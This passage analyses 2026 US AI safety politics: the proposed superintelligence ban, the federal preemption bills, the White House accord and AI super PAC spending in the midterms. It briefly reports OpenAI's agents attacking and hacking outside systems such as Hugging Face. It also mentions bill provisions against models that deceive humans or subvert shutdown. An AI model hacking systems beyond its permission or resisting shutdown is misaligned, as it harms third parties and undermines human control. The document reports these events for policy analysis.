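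The gap between liberals and conservatives is a problem for groups that want support from both parties. In 2023 the two were about equally worried, and since then only liberals have become more worried. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising* (2026) found a similar difference by party, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling the risks very serious. Trump's opposition to slowing AI down could explain the gap just as well as anything advocates said.

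### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Earlier in 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, had already proposed to stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passed a safety law. Their bill cited the superintelligence statement. In the release *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Sanders's office also quoted Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as favoring a slowdown if others joined.

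On September 3 Sanders announced a direct ban with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Sanders called the Hugging Face attack a "wake-up call" and expected people to call him a Luddite and an alarmist. In an interview quoted by Narativ, he said he would rather be called an alarmist than "somebody who fell asleep at the switch". The two introduced the bill on September 23, with endorsements from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It would do the following:

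- **Ban superintelligence permanently.** Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, gives the two definitions: a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.
- **Pause advanced AI.** Work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place.
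- **Require federal permission afterwards.** Companies would need a charter, would submit plans before development and would need approval before public release.
- **Seek international agreements** to ban superintelligence elsewhere.

Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill resembles ControlAI's 2025 proposal to the White House, including its training threshold, but this does not show that Sanders and Casar took the idea from ControlAI.

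The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and this is its most disputed part. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists five of the six characteristics: the abilities to improve the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, modify the system's own functions, hack, and automate AI research. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which Common Dreams says the bill would prohibit.

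### Whether the bill would outlaw existing AI

The bill would make an AI system illegal if it had even one of the six traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. Sanders and Casar had announced that current models could hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own description the bill would outlaw models already in use. Reason added that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

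This criticism is sound. Someone who had downloaded a capable open-weight model could break the law just by keeping it, if the model could deceive people. Supporters could answer that dangerous models should be illegal even if companies have already released them. But that would mean recalling current technology, which is a much larger demand than banning future superintelligence. Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems.

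Some people who want strong regulation also oppose the bill. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who urged the Senate in 2023 to create an AI agency, thought a temporary pause might be necessary, even one lasting years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he rejected a permanent ban by one country alone. He was responding to the version announced on September 3. Sanders and Casar's summary of that version, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that merely "match" human performance. News reports on the introduced bill did not mention that wording.

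Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, one of the safety movement's main links to conservatives, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Opponents of regulation were harsher. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation argued that a ban would sacrifice both medical advances and lower costs for families (ITIF 2026). The Patriot Post's *Sanders Wants to Criminalize AI* (2026) called AI a socialist senator's "convenient excuse" for more government control.

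China is the hardest practical problem for a pause. CAISI had judged that the best Chinese model it tested that spring was about eight months behind the American frontier. If American developers stopped for a year and Chinese developers did not, the American lead would probably disappear. Sanders answered that the two countries could negotiate as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had over nuclear weapons, but his bill would start the American pause immediately, even without a deal.

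### Casar's narrower proposal

In early November Casar posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He then called for a "skinny bill" on this alone in the next Congress and thought it might win over some Republicans. The bill would avoid the fight over a new federal department and leave most uses of AI unaffected.

The ban would still need a definition. When asked how it would work, Casar pointed to his and Sanders's earlier bill, but Reason found that the bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it. A day before Casar's post, the evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because Anthropic used AI in its own research. A strict ban would therefore forbid using AI in AI research, which companies already do. A looser ban might let AI write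 code and suggest experiments as long as people chose what to build, but inspectors would struggle to tell when that choice had become a formality.

### The nonprofits' lawsuit

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' own warnings about the threat to humanity.

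Executives' warnings make it awkward for their companies to call the danger imaginary. A judge may still hesitate to halt an industry over harm that has not happened, particularly while Congress is debating the same question. The suit could also discourage executives from giving such warnings, because plaintiffs would be quoting them in court.

### Do radical demands help moderate ones?

The radical flank effect is sociologists' term for the influence of a movement's radicals on its moderates. Radicals may make moderates look reasonable, or make the whole cause look extreme. In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), Herbert Haines found that outside donations to moderate civil rights groups grew as radical groups became more active in the 1960s. The donors may have been responding to other events of the decade, so the evidence is only suggestive.

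Experiments give firmer evidence. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, showed 2,772 people descriptions of animal-rights or climate groups. The presence of a radical group raised support for a moderate one. Radical tactics such as property damage caused this effect, not radical goals. Groups such as ControlAI pursue a radical goal, a ban on superintelligence, through ordinary lobbying, so the study gives little reason to expect their demand to help moderates.

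In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found across six experiments that extreme protests reduced support for the movement behind them. The finding is relevant to Stop AI, a small group whose members have been arrested for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

Outside the laboratory, radical protests may increase support for moderate groups only slightly. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway around London. Support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from about 50 to 53 percent, and the rise was linked to awareness of the protests. The survey had no comparison group of people who had not heard of the protests, so it cannot prove that they caused the rise.

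*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who saw headlines about catastrophic AI risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is reassuring for safety groups that work with child-safety or labor advocates. The experiments did not test whether hearing about extinction makes a legislator more likely to vote for an audit requirement.

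Events in Congress also leave unclear how proposing a ban affects support for more moderate bills. Cruz blocked Warner's more moderate bill six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their ban, so the more extreme proposal was not enough to get Warner's bill passed. But Cruz's reported objections did not concern the ban, and he would probably have raised them anyway. Nobody appears to have run an experiment that shows some voters Warner's bill alone, shows others both bills, and compares the two groups' support for Warner's.

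## Bargaining over a national standard

Most safety groups were asking for binding rules on frontier developers, not a ban. In 2026 members of Congress began to offer such rules, usually on the condition that states give up making their own. The groups had to decide whether to accept preemption and, if so, what to demand in return.

### The case for a deal

Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* argued for settling early. He wrote a few months after the Senate rejected the moratorium, when many safety advocates expected public concern about AI to help them. Leicht thought that their allies on jobs and child safety would not fight for a clause on frontier testing, so negotiators could drop it whenever it made a deal harder to reach. He also feared that a rich industry super PAC would scare congressional offices away from safety groups. He expected the advocates of fast development to lose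 influence too as the public turned against AI, which gave both sides a reason to settle soon.

Dean Ball, who led the drafting of Trump's AI Action Plan, had proposed turning SB 53 into federal law in return for preemption. Leicht thought this was too little, because SB 53 already existed and seemed likely to survive. He wanted at least some light testing before release, or basic rules for the companies themselves. In exchange, Congress would preempt state laws on frontier safety and a few other subjects where differing state rules were burdensome. He advised both sides to start talking in private, since a safety group that bargained openly with industry could lose its allies even if no law followed.

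State governments' limited capacity is another reason to want federal rules. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. Illinois will require audits, but the developers will pay the auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke their licenses.

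Bullock also cites the administration's use of export-control powers on June 12, 2026, to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock expects officials to keep improvising with powers designed for other purposes until Congress gives them better ones.

### The case against

In June 2026, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake." He argued that states had protected families while Congress stalled, and that a federal ceiling would stop states from responding to new harms.

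Bullock shares much of this concern. States wrote their frontier laws as first steps, and he expects them to pass stronger ones as the risks become harder to deny. Preemption would block those future laws as well as the existing ones. Because Congress rarely legislates, rules that were good enough for 2026 could stay in force long after they became inadequate. Under a broad deal, child-safety groups would also have to give up state protections in exchange for frontier rules that do little for children.

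Whether to accept a deal depends heavily on how much state law Congress would override. Bullock thinks trading the state frontier laws for equivalent federal ones would be "a very reasonable compromise", and that most of the AI safety community would then support the bill or stay neutral. A deal also requires a federal agency willing to enforce it. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, and if his department neglected the new rules, the public could lose the state protections and gain little. Refusing a deal makes sense only if advocates are likely to get a better offer before a catastrophe occurs.

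### The offers from March to September

The White House made the first offer in its March 2026 recommendations to Congress. It proposed replacing state AI laws that imposed "undue burdens" with a minimally burdensome national standard, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws against fraud and for protecting consumers and children, and would decide how their own agencies used AI. But they could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon". SB 53 and the RAISE Act both regulate development, so safety groups would have lost their two main achievements and gained very little in return.

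#### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Two more members of each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. Trahan had favored stricter oversight of AI and wrote that Claude Mythos's cyber abilities had persuaded her to support the bill.

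Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, much as they do under SB 53. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that they would also face audits twice a year. The auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate, whereas the Illinois standard is only whether the company followed its own plan. CAISI would leave NIST, become a regulator and receive $100 million a year, ten times its existing budget.

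In return, states would lose the power for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said the three state frontier laws would be "federalized", and Roll Call noted that the bill did not distinguish this from preemption.

Bullock doubts that courts would limit the phrase to those three laws. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow states to do. By the same reasoning, a state rule about selling chatbots could count as a rule about training them. Bullock is nearly certain that the draft would override part of a Texas law that bans developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also override Idaho's chatbot law if companies could comply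 only by changing how they train their models.

The draft was also vague about what would follow a bad audit. CAISI could penalize a developer that hired no auditor or withheld records, but perhaps not one that ignored the auditor's recommendations. Trahan's office signaled that it might fix this and strengthen the whistleblower section.

Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but said it did not justify overriding the states. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written.

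#### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described it as drawn from the June draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts the developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations into three tiers:

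- **All frontier developers** would publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- **Large developers**, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that they followed it.
- **Very large developers**, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would also hire a licensed verifier to assess whether their precautions were adequate. The verifier would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months.

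The licensing system partly addresses Bullock's worry about undemanding auditors by giving verifiers a reason to be strict with the companies that hire them. The department must revoke a verifier's license if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected. The verifier can keep its license if it shows that it reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to make.

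The department would apply a standard that is weaker than it sounds, because precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A developer that predicted enormous medical benefits could use this test to justify a considerable chance of disaster, and nobody can yet measure either side with much confidence. The department could also raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it, so it could not extend the rules to dangerous models trained with fewer operations.

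The bill's definition of an incident improves on state law. It includes any loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one was hurt, which would probably cover the hacks that SB 53 missed. But the bill's list of definitions does not include "loss of control", so companies might disagree about when to report.

The bill's sponsors said that uniform national standards would avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). State attorneys general could still sue under the federal rules for up to $1 million for each day of a violation, such as failing to report an incident.

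Some safety organizations and companies endorsed the bill, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Fathom (2026), which supports independent verification, called the bill the most complete federal framework yet for such verification. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pushed for a committee vote in September and new language on containing models. On September 16, ten House members, three of them Republicans, called the recent incidents "warning shots" and urged House leaders to act before "true catastrophes" occurred.

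#### The Senate draft

Besides the power to block unsafe models, the Senate negotiators' draft would create a duty of care, going further in that respect than either House bill. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws, Stan reported, citing Reuters.

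The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests. These details matter more than the power to block a release, because an agency that relied on a developer's own tests would rarely have the evidence to use that power. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz had canceled a committee session on the bill before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

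### Two proposals after the election

On November 19 lawmakers released two new plans. Trahan published a section-by-section summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service.

The other plan was an outline of the SAFE AI Act by Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would also give the government emergency authority to stop a model that posed "a serious and immediate danger".

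Jacobs and Beyer had signed the September letter with Obernolte and Trahan, so the two plans come from members who have worked together. But Jacobs and Beyer also cosponsored the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal Trump's order against state AI laws, according to *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*, from Rep. Don Beyer's office. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. A combined bill would have to settle their disagreement over preemption.

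| Offer | Effect on state law | Who checks developers | Power to order corrections or stop a model | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House recommendations, March | Ceiling on rules for AI development | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Ceiling on rules for AI development, for three years | Licensed private auditors, twice a year | Auditors recommend corrections; duty to make them unclear | Up to $1 million a day |
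| FRONTIER Act, July | Uniform national standards, meant to avoid a state patchwork | Private auditors yearly; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Verifiers recommend corrections; a court can order compliance with the reporting and audit rules | Up to $1 million a day |
| Senate draft, September | Overrides state AI laws; duration not public | Still in dispute | Government can block a release; company can go to court | None reported |
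| SAFE AI Act outline, November | Floor | Outside reviewers | Government can stop a model in an emergency | Civil penalties |

### The Illinois law under two of the offers

Illinois's SB 315 shows how much it matters whether a national standard is a floor or a ceiling. If Congress enacted the June draft on January 1, 2027, the day the Illinois law takes effect, the draft's three-year ceiling would last until the start of 2030.

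Illinois could not require developers to publish safety frameworks during that time, because those documents mainly describe how a company trains and tests models before release. It would also lose the independent audits due in 2028 and 2029. The duty to report incidents might partly survive. The June draft exempts "post-deployment activities", so Illinois could argue that it may still require reports about models already on sale. Its argument would be much weaker for models still in testing. Trahan's office said the law would be "federalized", which suggests she expected little of it to remain.

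In exchange, Illinois residents would get federal audits that were more frequent and required auditors to answer a harder question. The state's attorney general could enforce the federal rules. This might be a good trade if CAISI quickly licensed competent auditors and punished companies that ignored them. If it did not, Illinois would have to wait until 2030 to restart its own program.

Under the SAFE AI Act outline, Illinois would keep its whole law. Developers would have to follow both federal and state rules, and Illinois could later add duties that Congress had left out. Compliance would cost developers more, especially if the definitions differed. Illinois could reduce that cost without a federal ceiling on state rules by accepting a federal audit that met its own standard, much as SB 315 already allows for incident reports.

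### The coalition's minimum demands

On September 16, the day the House members wrote to their leaders, 20 organizations and five individuals sent a letter to the Senate (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They called for standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They also asked Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

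Safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the Secure AI Project and FAR.AI signed. So did groups with broader aims, such as Public Citizen, Common Sense Media, Demand Progress Action and Issue One. Individual signers included Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. ControlAI and PauseAI US were not on the list, although their absence alone does not show that they opposed the demands.

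No offer clearly meets all three:

- **The White House recommendations** fail on state authority, and a "minimally burdensome" standard is a poor match for the binding safety rules the signers wanted.
- **The Great American AI Act** includes mandatory audits and lets the government set minimum standards for companies' safety documents, but its three-year ceiling conflicts with the third demand.
- **The FRONTIER Act** also includes audits and has the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks. Developers would still choose their own risk thresholds, however, and the sponsors' wish for uniform standards is hard to reconcile with a floor.
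- **The Senate draft** has the strongest government power over releases but would override state laws and leaves testing unsettled.
- **The SAFE AI Act outline** meets the demand for a floor and promises outside checks. Its bill text will have to show whether the government or the companies set the safety standards.

The letter is also evidence against part of Leicht's argument. He expected groups focused on children or jobs to abandon frontier safety once they had to agree on a specific policy. Yet Common Sense Media signed a letter whose minimum included frontier standards but not further protections for children from chatbots. Signing a letter is easy, though, and Leicht's prediction would face a harder test if companies offered strong child-safety rules in return for dropping the audits.

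Stating a shared minimum also makes it harder for a company or a senator to win over one group with a small concession. But groups may then have to either reject a useful bill or break a public commitment. Those that had endorsed the FRONTIER Act could face this choice if the sponsors kept a ceiling in the new version.

### The White House accord

While Congress argued over binding rules, Trump offered a voluntary alternative. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The one-page agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump compared it to a constitution and called it "morally binding", but a signer that broke it would face no legal penalty.

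David Sacks said companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety because of Trump's leadership. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said safety is how companies earn trust. A voluntary agreement has the advantage that it can take effect at once, without 60 Senate votes. This one also brought in Meta and xAI, along with companies that already published more detailed safety plans. The signers accepted outside evaluation in principle, which could make it awkward for them to oppose every law that requires it.

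Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic but called the accord only "a start". The coalition had made the main objection two weeks earlier, when it wrote that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. Jacobs repeated the point in November, saying that "no industry gets to police itself".

News on the day of the signing strengthened the critics' case. The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. If that report is right, the company already had people looking for danger but lacked a reason to listen to them. Companies could also ignore an outside evaluator with no power to order changes.

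The accord mentions future "laws or regulations", so it leaves room for binding rules, but a senator who wanted to avoid a difficult vote could cite it as proof that the industry was dealing with the problem. Safety groups could make the accord more useful by asking each signer to name its evaluators and publish their findings. A refusal would give Congress a better reason to act than another general complaint about self-regulation.

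### The bargain facing the next Congress

In the November release, Beyer said the SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still seeking advice on the text and working with the relevant committees. In practice, both November plans are proposals for the next Congress.

The offers of 2026 suggest that refusing early terms helped the safety groups. In March the White House offered very little in return for a broad ceiling. By June a proposed three-year ceiling came with audits, and by November a Republican had agreed to sponsor a floor. Mythos, the Hugging Face attack and the election also each changed what lawmakers would accept. Leicht's warning about delay still has some force, because none of the better offers has become law and the models have continued to improve.

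Even in a Democratic Congress, a national minimum standard that lets states set stricter rules will need some Republican support, and the Trump administration has asked for a standard that states cannot exceed. Companies may also press harder for that kind of standard once the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January.

A narrow ceiling is the most plausible compromise. Congress could override only those state duties that a working federal program had already replaced, leave child-safety and consumer laws alone, and restore the states' powers automatically if the federal audits stopped. Companies would get one set of rules for frontier development, and states would not have to wait three years to respond if the program failed. This compromise would still fall short of the coalition's third demand.

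Maloy's reason for supporting a floor may help persuade Republicans who dislike that compromise. She said the SAFE AI Act "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

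## Answering the industry's election money

Any deal on a national standard depends on who sits in Congress. In August 2025, technology executives and investors launched a super PAC, Leading the Future, to influence who gets elected. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future's backers want light regulation and federal preemption. The network has received $125 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026).

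The founders modeled Leading the Future on Fairshake, a network through which cryptocurrency companies spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Fairshake rewarded crypto-friendly candidates in both parties and attacked those who favored strict rules on crypto. When Senator Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, lost his seat that year, Fairshake claimed credit. Congress then passed a major law on stablecoins, a type of digital currency, as CNBC noted in a report posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

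Advocates of AI regulation feared a repeat. Eth had concluded in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that the AI industry would achieve similar political dominance "unless something changes". A super PAC can have this effect without winning many races, because legislators who expect millions of dollars in attack ads may drop a safety bill before anyone argues against it.

### Public First and its donors

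Two former members of Congress founded a rival network, Public First, later in 2025. The founders were Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican. They planned to spend $50 million to $100 million on the 2026 elections. Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of a tracker of technology money in politics, shows how each side divided its work by party.

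| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC, led by Carson |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values, led by Stewart |
| Nonprofit that need not name its donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Spending on candidates by July 2026 | $24.7 million: 38% for Republicans, 29% for Democrats, 33% against Democrats | $20.8 million: 75% for Democrats, 23% for Republicans |

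Separate arms let one network send opposite messages to different voters. Think Big told Utah Democrats that Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's arms also praised or criticized Trump depending on the audience. Koltai, who analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns from the midterms, found that the networks' advertisements often did not mention AI.

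Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Counting the July gift, at least 60 percent of the money therefore came from undisclosed donors.

### Taking money from an AI company

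Anthropic (2026) barred Public First Action from using either gift to influence an election. The restriction has less effect than it seems to, because a gift for public education lets other donors' money go to campaigns. *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money in May to the network's super PAC, which could spend it on campaigns.

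Critics say, much as Sacks did during the fight over state laws, that Anthropic is promoting policies that would benefit its business. They have a point, since the tighter export controls it wants on chips would hold back its Chinese competitors. In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) answered that effective rules mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". In July it asked that the government be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. That is a stronger answer, since such a power could badly hurt Anthropic's business.

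Leading the Future's donors have an interest too, because many of them own or invest in companies that state laws would regulate. Alex Bores, the assemblymember who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, accused them of acting for "personal profit and power". Josh Vlasto, who works with the network, presented its position as a matter of economic and national security. He said Bores wanted to hand AI oversight to "Albany bureaucrats" instead of advancing "serious, national solutions", according to City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026).

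Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, blamed Anthropic for starting the contest. He told Rogelberg for *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026) that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's support for state laws.

Dependence on Anthropic probably also limits what Public First can ask for. When Anthropic made its gifts, it set out policies that include testing, transparency and export controls, but not a pause in development or a ban on superintelligence. A group such as ControlAI could hardly expect this money to promote its main demand. Public First's independence would face a harder test if Anthropic opposed a safeguard that most safety groups wanted. The network could make its independence more credible by naming its other large donors.

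### The race in New York's 12th district

Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan when he learned, on November 16, 2025, that Leading the Future had chosen him as its main target. According to Bores (2026) in The Nation, the group promised three weeks later to spend at least $10 million against him. The district is heavily Democratic, so the June primary would in practice decide who represented it.

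The two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, according to Sledge (2026) in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Public First spent roughly $13 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent roughly $8 million opposing him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Rogelberg's total of $27 million is higher because it includes all the super PACs that favored AI safety, which together spent $19 million. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists two of these, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, alongside Public First's Democratic arm.

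The attacks concerned immigration more than AI. Bores had worked at Palantir, a data company with a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In January, Think Big spent $326,000 on an advertisement claiming that he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE". Bores said he had never worked on that contract and sent the group a letter demanding that it stop. He also said he had left Palantir over its work with ICE, although City & State noted that the controversy began well before he left. The attack was awkward for Leading the Future because Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of its backers. Vlasto replied that Lonsdale had given to the network's Republican arm, not to Think Big.

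Bores's supporters made the industry's money part of their case for him. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials in one break during a televised debate were about him. Think Big ran one saying that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. In another, which supported him, a robotic voice called itself "the AI super PAC funded by Trump's megadonors", and the third presented him as a champion of the working class.

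Bores lost on June 23 to another assemblymember, Micah Lasher. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Lasher had 39 percent and Bores 35 percent, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

### Two readings of the defeat

This was one of Leading the Future's first wins in a competitive race, and it kept a prominent author of a state AI law out of Congress. Kovacevich thinks such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. On this view, the network succeeded if a legislator elsewhere decided it was too risky to write an AI bill without the industry's approval.

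Public First's supporters pointed to the winner, Lasher, who had cosponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and who promised in his victory speech not to take his cues from either company's side. Nathan Calvin of Encode argued that a backlash against the industry's spending had lifted Bores from single digits in the polls. In an article posted by Encode, Carson called Bores's loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". He also credited pressure from Public First with leading OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. The Information described the result as a Pyrrhic victory for the industry, because it had turned a quiet primary into national news.

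The result is weak evidence that industry money can defeat an advocate of AI safety. Pro-safety super PACs spent more than twice as much on Bores as Leading the Future spent against him. Lasher also had help that had little to do with AI, including $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg and endorsements from Governor Hochul and the retiring incumbent. Observers had expected him to win. Bloomberg's money and Leading the Future's together came to about $18 million, close to the $19 million on Bores's side.

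Carson's reading also favors his own network. Public First had put most of its money behind one candidate and could not claim to have elected a champion of AI regulation. Lasher's support for similar rules limited the damage, but Public First had not backed him.

### From the primaries to November

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, about 42 percent of it on the Bores race. They then became much more cautious. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left.

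Observers who spoke to Sledge attributed the retreat to public anger over data centers and jobs. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Another possible reason is that safe seats suit a network that mainly wants allies in Congress. Its spokesman spoke in July of building a "deep bench of pro-innovation champions", according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

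AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats during the whole election cycle. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, followed their candidates in the closest races. Four of those races show how both sides did:

| Race | Candidate | Main support from AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million from American Mission and Building the Future, which supports data centers | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
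| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (R) | $590,000 from American Mission | Conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (D) | $260,000 from Think Big | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida, 25th district | Scott Singer (R) | $857,000 from Defending Our Values | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | $274,000 from Defending Our Values | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

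About 95 percent of the industry side's money in these races supported losing candidates. Public First did little better, with about three-quarters of its money going to Singer. It spent more than three times as much as Leading the Future in the Florida race, and its candidate still lost. Most Republicans backed by either side in the closest races lost. Public First nevertheless called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

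### How safe seats inflate a win rate

A super PAC can raise its win rate by supporting candidates who are almost certain to win. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* reported that Leading the Future claimed early success after easy primary victories in Texas and North Carolina. Kovacevich noted that AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who win most of their races regardless of who pays for advertisements.

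Fairshake provides the clearest worked example. Its spokesman said after the midterms that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how competitive they were:

- **Clear or likely favorites:** 74 wins in 74 races, or 100 percent.
- **Competitive races:** 10 wins in 18 races, or 56 percent.

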